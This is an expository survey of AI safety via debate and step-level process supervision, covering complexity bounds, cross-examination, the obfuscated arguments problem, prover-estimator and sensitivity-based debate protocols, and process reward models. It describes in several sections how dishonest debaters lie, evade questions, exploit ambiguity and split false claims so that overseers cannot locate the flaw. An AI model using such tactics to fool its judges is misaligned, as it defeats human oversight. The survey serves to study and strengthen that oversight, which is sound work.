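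In the other direction, suppose a judge reads at most ℓ bits. The judge can choose each bit based on the earlier ones, but all possible runs together still read fewer than 2^ℓ positions, which is polynomial if ℓ is a constant times log n. The debaters can leave out rounds that the judge would never read, and a table of polynomial length can describe everything the judge might do. The result is an ordinary debate of polynomial length, with the table as the extra text.

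The same counting gives a lower limit. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits of the question, the judge must be able to look at any one of them, which requires reading at least log₂ n bits. For a question of a million bits, this minimum is about 20. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that about 20 queries are enough for a question of that size, however complex the problem, but their upper bound depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If the circuit has n² gates, for example, cross-examination takes 43 bits.

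Complexity theorists had already studied judges who read very little. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995), Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues imagined a voter too busy to follow more than a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a debate format in which the judge can identify the winner with high probability by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The format encodes the debaters' statements so that a flaw shows up in many places, as in the PCP theorem. Drucker later reduced the length of such debates to little more than the size of the original judge's circuit.

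This doesn't contradict the lower limit of log₂ n, because Condon and colleagues let the judge read the whole question and count only the bits the judge reads from the debate. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits read from both, a judge who tosses coins still needs to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

#### What the bit count leaves out

For a circuit of 2³⁰ gates, the judge reads only 33 bits, but Alice still has to write more than a billion, or 128 mebibytes. Somebody also has to look up which inputs belong to the gate that Bob names. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume debaters with unlimited computing power. They list as open questions how the number of bits the judge reads changes with realistic debaters and with human judgement as an oracle.

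Bits are also a poor measure of a person's effort. Naming one of 10,000 clauses takes 14 bits and the lawyer's verdict takes one more, but the lawyer may need an hour to reach that verdict. The bit count shows how few places a judge has to look at, not how hard it is to judge what is there.

Irving and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They continue until their disagreement is about a single inference. A judge may be able to check that a conclusion follows from three agreed statements about "functors" without knowing what a functor is. Alice can't keep rejecting earlier statements, because she has already committed to where the first mistake is. Irving and colleagues expect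 readers to feel uneasy about this procedure, and they treat whether people can judge such disputes reliably as an empirical question.

### Asking copies of the opponent

Barnes and colleagues had earlier used "cross-examination" for a different technique, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no access to what has happened since, so it can't adapt its answer to the current dispute.

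They introduced this because dishonest debaters were exploiting ambiguity. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". The true number is four, and the debater has counted 5 twice. If the opponent disputes the first half, the debater says that "between" includes both ends and lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second half, the debater uses the same definition and lists 5 and 7. Each half is true by itself, but the counts can't be added because both ranges include 5. With more complicated concepts, the debater can also change the definition to suit whichever part the opponent disputes.

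Asking the earlier copy a question fixes the definition before the opponent chooses what to attack. If the definition includes both ends, the opponent attacks the claim that the two counts add up to the total. If it excludes 5 from the second range, the opponent attacks the count of two. If different copies give different definitions, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

In theory, this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Such a certificate wouldn't fit in a transcript, but the copies can answer questions about any part of it, and a liar can't change the parts that nobody has asked about yet. Barnes and colleagues think the game may have no stable solution, because a debater benefits from being unpredictable to the opponent's copies while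 staying consistent with its own.

### Other forms of supervision, sorted by complexity class

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) uses the same approach to compare debate with other proposals for supervising AI. It treats the human as a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult the model during training. A proposal "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a strategy that makes every optimally trained model answer correctly. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal may be more powerful than its place in the table suggests.

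| Proposal | How it works | Class accessed |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies a human's answers | P |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification | The model copies a human who can consult the model | PSPACE, later raised to EXPTIME |
| Approval-based amplification | The human consults the model and rates its answers | PSPACE, later raised to EXPTIME |
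| Recursive reward modelling | The human and the model together train a second model to give rewards | PSPACE, later raised to EXPTIME |
| Market making | One model predicts the human's verdict while another looks for arguments that change it | EXPTIME |
| Debate with questions to copies | Debaters can question earlier copies of each other | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | Messages can refer to texts of any length | R, all problems that some program can decide |

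The result for amplification shows how a human who checks only small steps can in theory supervise an exponentially long computation. Suppose we want to know what a program's memory contains at step 2¹⁰⁰. To find what one cell contains, the human asks the model about a few neighbouring cells one step earlier and applies the program's rule. The questions stay short, since 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. An optimally trained model gives the same answer as this human to every question, so it is right about the memory's starting contents, then about the first step, and so on to the last.

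The argument holds only if the model is right at all those steps. If it is wrong about a single cell at one step, the error can spread to all later steps while each later answer still agrees with the answers it relies on. Training can compare only a tiny fraction of the answers, so a model may look almost perfect and still get the last step wrong.

#### The objection that nobody can play optimally

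A commenter on Hubinger's post argued more generally that the existing safety arguments for these proposals don't establish the safety of any model that someone could actually build. The commenter assumed that P and PSPACE differ, and that in practice nobody can build machines that solve problems outside P. According to the commenter, a model that reached the optimum under these proposals would solve such problems, and the existing safety arguments are about models at the optimum.

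In reply, another commenter compared the proofs to convergence proofs in machine learning, which show that a training method would find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. Nobody has unlimited resources, but a method with such a proof may still deserve more trust than one without. The same commenter doubted that complexity classes describe people well. A person can solve a small instance of an NP-complete problem, such as a 3-SAT formula with fewer than ten clauses, but can't solve a large instance of a problem in P, such as multiplying a trillion numbers together.

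Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models don't automatically apply to real ones, and concluded that developers need additional guarantees for models that fall short of the optimum. Like Irving and colleagues before, Hubinger described the proofs in the work as something like analogies. Irving and colleagues had also written that no practical system can play optimally, so what matters is near-optimal play. They hoped that debaters near the optimum would try to be honest and only miss some arguments, but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

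The first premise is too strong for problems of a fixed size. Checkers on an 8 by 8 board is weakly solved, so a program can always get at least a draw from the starting position. But the objection succeeds for the hardest questions, and none of the replies restores the guarantee. The theorems still show that a weak judge doesn't in itself limit what debate can settle, but we need some other way to establish whether real debaters come close enough to optimal play.

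### Whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie

Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Theorem 1 guarantees that every false answer has a refutation. The central claim adds that an opponent of similar ability can find the refutation, state it within the limit and convince the judge. Irving and colleagues say this has to be tested separately for each setting.

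"AI safety via debate" reports a test using pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few bright pixels. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not fake. When the judge saw six random pixels, it identified 59.4 per cent of the digits. In six-pixel debates, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because the judge had an easier choice in debates, between two digits rather than ten. But the scoring favoured the liar, since a debate counted as lost if any of the nine possible lies succeeded.

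The outcome also depends on the rules, and a true answer can lose if they exclude the evidence that supports it. When the liar could change the claimed digit during the debate, the honest side's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4 per cent. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest that this was because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could have refuted an "8" by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules didn't allow it.

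The central claim can fail in several other ways:

- The judge may already believe the lie and reject every argument against it.
- The lie may take one sentence and its refutation a hundred pages.
- The conclusion may rest on many weak pieces of evidence, so that no single one decides it. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters should then state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack overconfidence.
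- Alice may be much stronger than Bob. Using the same model for both sides avoids this.
- Both debaters may become honest during training and forget how to expose lies, after which one of them can start lying again and win for a while.

Debates between people gave less encouraging results than the game with digits. Barnes and colleagues used physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes. In early trials without a fixed structure, intelligent and motivated judges did not reliably pick the right answer even after about an hour on a debate.

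The dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion back to the strongest part of their case. Barnes and colleagues made evasion harder by focusing each round on one disputed claim, and later by allowing questions to copies of the opponent. But in some debates the honest side was sure a long argument was wrong and still couldn't say where the mistake was.

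## Debaters with limited computing power, and arguments whose flaw is hard to find

The proof that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE relies on an opponent who always knows which part of a false claim to dispute. In the debate about primes of up to 300 digits, Bob might need about 10¹⁵⁰ steps to find that part, and in a game he may have to search the whole tree below a position. Lying takes Alice almost no work, because she can write down two plausible counts that add up to a false total without knowing which of them is wrong.

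No real AI system can carry out 10¹⁵⁰ steps, so a useful guarantee has to show that an honest debater can win by doing about as much work as the dishonest one, or about as much as it takes to find the answer.

### A false claim whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) calls this difficulty the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits a false claim into many plausible sub-claims. At least one of them is wrong, but neither debater can say which.

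One of their examples, slightly adapted here, concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know the truth. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She divides the range in which the smaller factor could lie into 100 intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Ninety-nine of these sub-claims are true. Bob knows that one is false, but finding it is as hard as factoring the number, because each correct choice would narrow the range a hundredfold and about 150 correct choices would reveal the factor. If Bob picks an interval at random, he is right one time in 100, and Alice can then split that interval into 100 more.

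Bob can support his answer with a proof that the test for primes is reliable. Alice may reply that one of the lemmas must be wrong, although she can't say which. The judge now has two long arguments, and the objection to each is that some unidentified step must be wrong. Checking a random step rarely helps the judge choose between them, because Bob's argument has no errors and the check would almost never find an error in Alice's.

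Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat debate. Bob could explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. Alice's failure to find a bad lemma would then count against her, while Bob's failure to find the factor would not count against him. But in their debates about physics puzzles, the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones. Debaters could produce them with a simple recipe:

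1. Choose a statement that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Argue that the statement is true and that it implies your answer.
3. Repeat this for the new statement.

If the answer is wrong and the statements are independent, ten of them will all be true only about one time in a thousand. The debater almost certainly has some false statements to build an argument from, but doesn't know which.

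The honest arguments were also long and fragile. In one, the debater had written about 30 statements and was less than halfway through. The largest disagreement about any of its final statements was over whether the statement was certain or only 96 per cent likely. Judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident in a statement to favour the honest side.

An expert can be right to feel sure of an answer and still lose such a debate. Experts often rely on experience with similar problems, but an argument that a layperson can follow may have a completely different structure, in which case that experience doesn't help the expert find the flaw.

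Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may toss coins, which is far less than PSPACE. They would trust an argument only if random checks could expose a false one, so the argument must be small, or robust enough that it fails only if many of its steps are wrong.

### Doubly-efficient debate, where Alice writes everything out

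In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol for arguments short enough to write out in full. The task is a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, and some of these steps ask for a human judgement. The debate has three stages:

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including her prediction of each human verdict.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
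3. The judge checks only that step, which takes at most one human verdict.

Bob can always find an error in Alice's record, if there is one, because he carries out the same instructions and compares the two records. At the first step where they differ, Alice started from correct inputs and got a wrong result. The honest side therefore always wins, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The honest side's work is at most a constant times T log T, and the number of human verdicts doesn't grow with T. The format is the cross-examination described earlier for circuits, but here the honest debater has limited computing power.

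If the judge can't pick out single steps from a long record, the debaters can repeatedly halve the computation, as in the debate about primes. The judge's time then grows roughly in proportion to the memory the computation uses, rather than to the square of that memory as in the single-prover protocols.

#### When people disagree

People don't always give the same verdict, so the full protocol works with probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with instructions to exclude studies that have clear methodological flaws. Suppose Alice excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the share who find one is close enough to three quarters.

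This version requires a form of robustness, meaning that if every probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human answers grows with K², so the method saves nothing unless K is well below the square root of T. For an arbitrary computation, K can be as large as T. Even when K = 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million answers on the disputed step. A tighter proof could reduce this number, but estimating a probability precisely always takes many samples.

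#### When the debaters hold a certificate

Often nobody has written the instructions yet. The researcher may ask whether caffeine improves learning and leave the AI to propose a method. Alice first writes a certificate, which here is a plan with a justification for each part. The rest of the debate is about the instructions "check that every part of the plan is clearly correct, then carry it out". The protocol covers any problem whose "yes" answers have a certificate that a person could verify given enough time to think.

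The limit on the honest debaters' work applies only once they have the certificate. An AI might spend a year searching for a satisfying assignment, but defending it takes only as long as checking it. Bob has to prove only that Alice's certificate fails, not that no certificate exists, so her failure to produce one doesn't prove that the answer is "no".

#### Arguments too long to write out

Alice has to write out a complete argument in steps that people can judge. For the win in forty half-moves discussed earlier, that would be a strategy of about 3.5 × 10²⁹ lines.

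Arguments about everyday matters can also be too long to check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up post, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. Human judgement and the model's reasoning are both computations, so under a standard assumption in computer science, one can translate the model's reasoning into steps a human can check, with only polynomial growth in length. But the translated argument may still be about as long as the training dataset.

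The natural remedy is to expand only the disputed part, but this requires Bob to know which part is wrong. Suppose the AI's own reasoning has a million steps, and each takes another million to explain to a person. Alice writes out the first million, Bob picks one, and Alice explains it in full, so she writes two million steps instead of a trillion. If the first million steps are questions that neither debater can answer, such as whether an interval contains a factor, the obfuscated arguments problem returns, because Alice can guess all the answers and Bob would have to expand every one.

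In one possible defence the post explores, Bob multiplies two secret primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice where the smaller factor lies. If she can't answer, she probably can't answer the questions in her own argument either. This defence requires Bob to create a problem together with its solution, which nobody can do efficiently for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions. Alice might also say "I don't know" about Bob's number and still claim to know about her own, and the post gives no precise way to show that the two questions are equally hard.

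### Prover-estimator debate, where Bob only states his doubts

A code reviewer often can't find the bug in a program but can say that the program probably has one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a protocol in which that is enough. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob states how likely he thinks it is to be right.
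2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims. Alice gains points if these imply a change in the direction she named, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the debate continues with that one.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

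Suppose Alice truthfully claims that a majority of three studies support a drug, and Bob puts the probability at only 20 per cent. Alice says this is too low. If Bob then says that each study independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting the drug, the majority claim has a probability of 97 per cent, and Alice gains the difference between the two figures. To avoid this, Bob has to understate the probabilities for individual studies as well, and Alice picks the study whose probability he understates most. Eventually he has to tell the truth, or the human judge exposes him. The points at stake grow in each round, so Alice's gain at that stage outweighs her earlier losses.

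Suppose the claim is that RSA-2048 is prime, which is false. Bob says that the claim is false and that each of the 100 sub-claims is 99 per cent likely to be true. These estimates are consistent because exactly one sub-claim is false. Alice picks an interval and must say whether 99 per cent is too high or too low. If she always says "too low" and the truth is revealed in the next round, she gains one point 99 times in 100 and loses 99 points the other time. She gains nothing on average, so Bob can defend himself without finding the factor.

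#### Why the argument has to be stable

An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is fragile. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 sub-claims that must all hold. Bob can put the probability of the main claim at 20 per cent, an error of 80 percentage points, by being wrong about each sub-claim by only 0.8 points, so Alice has no large error to point to. In the example with three studies, by contrast, an error of 80 points in the main claim means Bob must be wrong by at least 53 points about some study.

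A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the sub-claims can cause an error of at most ρ times ε in the main claim. Here ρ is 1.5 for the majority of three studies and 100 for the claim with 100 necessary parts. The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability differently, which left an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

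The main theorem shows that if Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable at each of d levels, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. It also shows that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that leaves her with almost no reward for wrong answers. This second result doesn't require stability, so fragile arguments don't help her defend a wrong answer. However, the protocol may reject a true claim if all the arguments for it are fragile.

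Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's by a factor that doesn't depend on how hard the sub-claims are. The factor includes 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each split. This is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten, so each split can have only a few. The proof shows only that a good strategy exists. It constructs the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities against the true answers, and obtaining those answers would take exponential time. AISI suspects that an exponential procedure is unavoidable without further assumptions. Developers would have to hope that training finds a good strategy some other way.

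### Sampling in proportion to the damage a lie could do

In 2026, Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Bob doesn't estimate any probabilities, and he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are true. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit ρ for how sensitive an argument may be. Each round then has three steps:

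1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and says which of them are true. By the agreed rule, her answers must lead to the answer she gave for the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to false answers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend on how much it matters to the conclusion. The debate continues with that sub-claim.

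After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer matches the verdict.

Suppose the claim is that a majority of the papers in a field support some modelling assumption, and each sub-claim is that one paper is sound and supports the assumption. Alice names two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers are sound and support the assumption, so she has lied about at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob draws at random from the papers she named, and each draw finds a lie with probability at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4, so a few draws are likely to expose her.

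Suppose instead that Alice says 50 out of 99 papers support the assumption. A single lie would make the majority false, so Bob can be certain only if he checks all 50. Under the new protocol, Alice loses because Bob can show that the argument is too sensitive without checking them all.

#### How to measure sensitivity

The measure is fractional block sensitivity, which complexity theorists introduced to study how many bits of an input an algorithm must read. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight. The weights must add up to at least 1 in every set of sub-claims that would reverse the conclusion if Alice's answers to all of them were false. The sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. If Bob uses weights with this total and picks one sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he finds a lie with probability at least 1/ρ whenever the conclusion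 is false.

With 66 supporting papers out of 99, a liar needs at least 17 false answers among the 66, so a weight of 1/17 on each of those 66 is enough. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. If exactly two thirds of the papers are supporting, the total approaches 4 as the number of papers grows.

| Alice's argument | Fewest lies that could reverse the conclusion | ρ | Chance of finding a lie in one draw |
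|---|---|---|---|
| A majority is enough, and all 99 papers support it | 50 | 2.0 | 51% |
| A majority is enough, and 66 of 99 support it | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| A majority is enough, and 50 of 99 support it | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 must support it, and all 99 do | 1 | 99 | 1% |

For more complicated rules, Bob can find the best weights by linear programming, a standard method for optimising a total under constraints. This sensitivity equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability, so prover-estimator debate and the new protocol cover the same arguments. The single-prover proofs for robust computations use a stricter version of the condition, in which every verdict has the same weight.

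#### What happens over several rounds

If Alice's main claim is false, each round leads to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ. After d rounds, the person judging the last claim catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, which is 1 in 64 for ρ = 4, q = 99 and d = 3. If the debate is repeated about 190 times, Bob catches a liar with a probability of 95 per cent, and people judge only about 190 questions instead of the 99³ = 970,299 final questions in the full tree of sub-claims. An honest Alice wins every time, provided that she can answer all the sub-claims correctly and find a decomposition within the limit.

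Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same claim with a single human verdict, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 answers and Bob would have to check them against his own predictions. The new protocol needs somewhat more human judgement but spares the debaters most of this work.

### Why no protocol can do much better without looking inside human judgement

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Suppose the final questions in a tree of depth d are all different, and every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Then any checker who is right at least 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the claim is true, needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ verdicts. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 58 verdicts. The bound applies even if the checker sees the whole tree, has help from an honest Bob and can question Alice without limit.

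The argument about the contract with one bad clause dealt with single verdicts. The proof extends it to sets of verdicts that together would reverse the conclusion. The count includes verdicts that Bob gets by predicting what a person would say, so the bound limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's.

The theorem treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker can learn a verdict only by asking for it. Li and colleagues point out that all earlier theoretical work on debate makes the same assumption, so a protocol that beats ρᵈ would have to relax it. IP = PSPACE shows how much a verifier can gain from access to more than verdicts, since sum-check works only because the verifier has the formula. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could similarly read the "code" behind human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption about people's verdicts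 would be enough.

### A strategy that works against every opponent

The new protocol also gives a stronger kind of guarantee than prover-estimator debate, which guarantees only that once Alice commits to a strategy, some strategy for Bob defeats it. Game theorists call the resulting balance a Stackelberg equilibrium. Bob's position is like that of a rock-paper-scissors player who sees the other's choice first. That player can always win, but no single choice beats all three.

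In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, so Bob can follow the same instructions against every Alice, and an honest Alice can follow hers against every Bob. This matters in training because both models keep changing. If Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, each change in Alice may make what Bob has learned useless, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice. In the new protocol, Bob only has to calculate weights and draw a sub-claim, which an ordinary program could do if the combining rule is formal.

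The two guarantees also cover different questions. In prover-estimator debate, Alice's answers are correct on all but a small fraction of questions of the kind used in training. She may still have an incentive to lie about the rest, which could include those that matter most. The new protocol's guarantee holds for each question separately.

Neither theorem shows that training produces the strategies it describes. A dominant strategy is easier to train for, but a model trained on a limited number of debates may still not learn it.

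### Long deductions and forced wins

These protocols do worst on long deductions. If the conclusion depends on every step, ρ equals the number of parts at each split, and ρᵈ equals the number of steps in the whole argument. Dividing the argument more finely doesn't change this. For example, Alice can halve a deduction of about a million steps 20 times, with ρ = 2 at each split, but ρᵈ is then 2²⁰, which is still about a million. Bob's random choices would be no more likely to find a single bad step than picking one step at random.

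The same is true of deep searches. In a chess game, ρ is 1 at each of Alice's turns, because one winning move is enough. If the opponent has 30 replies at each turn, ρ is 30 there, because every reply has to lose. The opponent has five turns in the win in ten half-moves, so these values multiply to 30⁵, the number of lines in a complete strategy. Sampling replies therefore does no better than random play.

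A fragile argument can still have a guarantee if debaters can write it out in full. The claim that all 10,000 clauses of a contract are sound is fragile, but debaters can easily go through every clause, so doubly-efficient debate works. A survey of a large literature may be too long to write out, but it is often robust enough for sampling. None of the three protocols covers arguments that are both fragile and too long to write out, which include most deep forced wins and very long deductions.

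Debate may still work for such arguments, but its reliability then depends on Bob's skill. A strong chess player doesn't choose replies at random, and the lower bound doesn't apply to a player who can use the rules of chess to find a refutation. The judge would be relying on that player's record, as people do with a chess engine, instead of on a theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining methods, with Lean proofs for mathematical sub-claims and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. The combination doesn't help with a long deduction in ordinary prose, where each step needs human judgement and an error in any step could invalidate the conclusion.

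Researchers disagree about how much this exclusion matters. Li and colleagues consider it natural, because one should distrust an argument that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. This reasoning is convincing for a majority of 50 papers out of 99, but less so for a claim such as "no part of this program leaks passwords", which is fragile because of its content and not because of how someone argued for it. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small or robust enough.

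AISI asks whether redundancy could make fragile arguments stable, as error correction does for unreliable hardware. Simple repetition doesn't, because extra checks don't make a flaw in a single step easier to find. For example, if a majority of three checks decides each of 100 necessary steps, ρ rises from 100 to 150.

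## Grading a language model's reasoning step by step

Process supervision is simpler than debate because the grader only scores the steps that a language model has written. Usually no opponent points to the weak step, and the grader can't ask random questions. How useful the scores are depends on whether the grader has learned to measure validity (whether the step follows from what came before) or promise (whether the model can still reach the goal).

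### Labels from people

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human labels for the steps in solutions to mathematics problems written by a version of GPT-4. Workers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step had to be reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and a positive step also had to make progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. The workers knew the final answer but had no reference solution.

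Suppose a solution has reached 5x = 2(3x − 7). The step "so 5x = 6x − 14" is graded positive, and "so 5x = 6x − 7" is graded negative. "The right-hand side is twice 3x − 7" is graded neutral, because it is true but adds nothing.

The instructions cover both validity and progress, but progress had little effect on the results. Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on the labels and used it to pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The chosen solution had the right answer for 78.2 per cent of the problems when neutral steps counted as good, and 77.4 per cent when they counted as bad. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good from then on, so their grader mainly measures validity.

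Progress matters more while a solution is still being written. In an early phase of the project, workers labelled several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Many of these solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. A grader that checks only validity would give such steps full marks.

An earlier definition combined the two ideas. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), Uesato and colleagues (2022) asked workers to find the first step that either contained wrong reasoning or made the correct solution unreachable unless the model revised that step. The second condition concerns promise, and judging promise in 3-SAT is as hard as solving the formula.

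### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with an automatic procedure. A second model, the completer, continues the solution from a given step eight times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The "soft" label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. The paper defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, so the labels measure the step's promise.

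The formula with four variables and five clauses shows the difference. Setting x₁ to true and setting it to false are both valid first steps. A completer that fills in the other three variables at random never succeeds after "true", but succeeds six times out of eight on average after "false". The labels therefore identify the dead end without anyone having to explain why it is one.

However, they measure promise only relative to the completer. In a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, a random completer would almost certainly fail after either choice, so both would get the label 0. Even a better completer can lead to a good step being mislabelled. If it succeeds one time in ten after a good step, there is a 43 per cent chance that all eight attempts fail and the step gets a hard label of 0.

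A bad step can also get a good label, because a completer may notice that setting x₁ to true was a mistake and go back and change it. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) warns that this happens more often with models that reflect on their own work. The method also takes a lot of computing. The researchers used about 23,000 hours on A100 chips to label roughly a million steps.

### What current graders measure

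Researchers still use the name "process reward model" for both kinds of grader, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes in a footnote. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the text before it. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) scores a step by the probability that the final answer will be correct.

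In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained graders on three kinds of labels and tested them in two ways. In the first test, the grader had to find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there was none. Its score, F1, combines its accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on correct ones. In the second test, the grader had to choose one of eight solutions and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct.

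| Source of the labels | Training samples | Finding the first wrong step (F1) | Choosing a right answer from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model judging each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels, which mostly record validity, are best for finding errors, but labels based on promise do slightly better at predicting answers. This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the figures in the last column differ by only one point and a majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2 per cent. But Zhang and colleagues also found that four published graders gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40 per cent of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these graders were partly scoring outcomes.

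The two kinds of scores also have to be combined differently. If each score is the probability that a step is valid, multiplying the scores gives an estimate for the whole solution. Multiplying scores for promise makes no sense, because a solution whose chance of success stays at 50 per cent for ten steps would get a total of about one in a thousand. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score works better for graders trained on sampled continuations.

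*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from sampled continuations with human labels. The two kinds of label agreed on only 61 to 67 per cent of steps, and using larger models to write the continuations did not improve agreement. When the researchers stopped counting continuations that succeeded by correcting the step being labelled, agreement rose to between 67 and 71 per cent. They treat the remaining disagreement as noise, arguing that a step's correctness can't depend on which model continues from it. That is true of validity, but a model's chance of reaching the correct answer from a step does depend on the model, so some of the disagreement may arise because the two kinds of label measure different things.

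Agreement can be higher in other tasks. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels a step by comparing the completer's success rate after the step with the rate before it. The researchers reviewed 450 labels by hand and kept 404. They were correcting existing labels rather than labelling steps from scratch, which probably raised agreement.

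*PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that search documents to answer questions. It used a frontier model to check its labels and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the label depended on whether a passage added useful new information. Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, but the result fits the pattern that usefulness is harder to grade than correctness.

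### The argument that step grading limits a model

Some researchers argue that grading steps puts a ceiling on what a model can learn:

1. A step earns a high score only if the grader can endorse it.
2. Some correct steps rest on a deep search, or on judgement stored in the model's trained weights.
3. These steps have no justification short enough for the grader to check.
4. Training on the grader's scores therefore holds the model below what it could do.

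The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends a version of this argument in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*. He discusses a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In this proposal, an AI working on a project suggests one step at a time, and people audit some of the suggestions. They train the AI only on how good a suggestion looks before anyone carries it out, never on its consequences. This is meant to avoid rewarding an AI for gaining money, influence or computing power that happens to help with its task. Byrnes agrees that the proposal achieves this, but expects the resulting AI to be much less capable.

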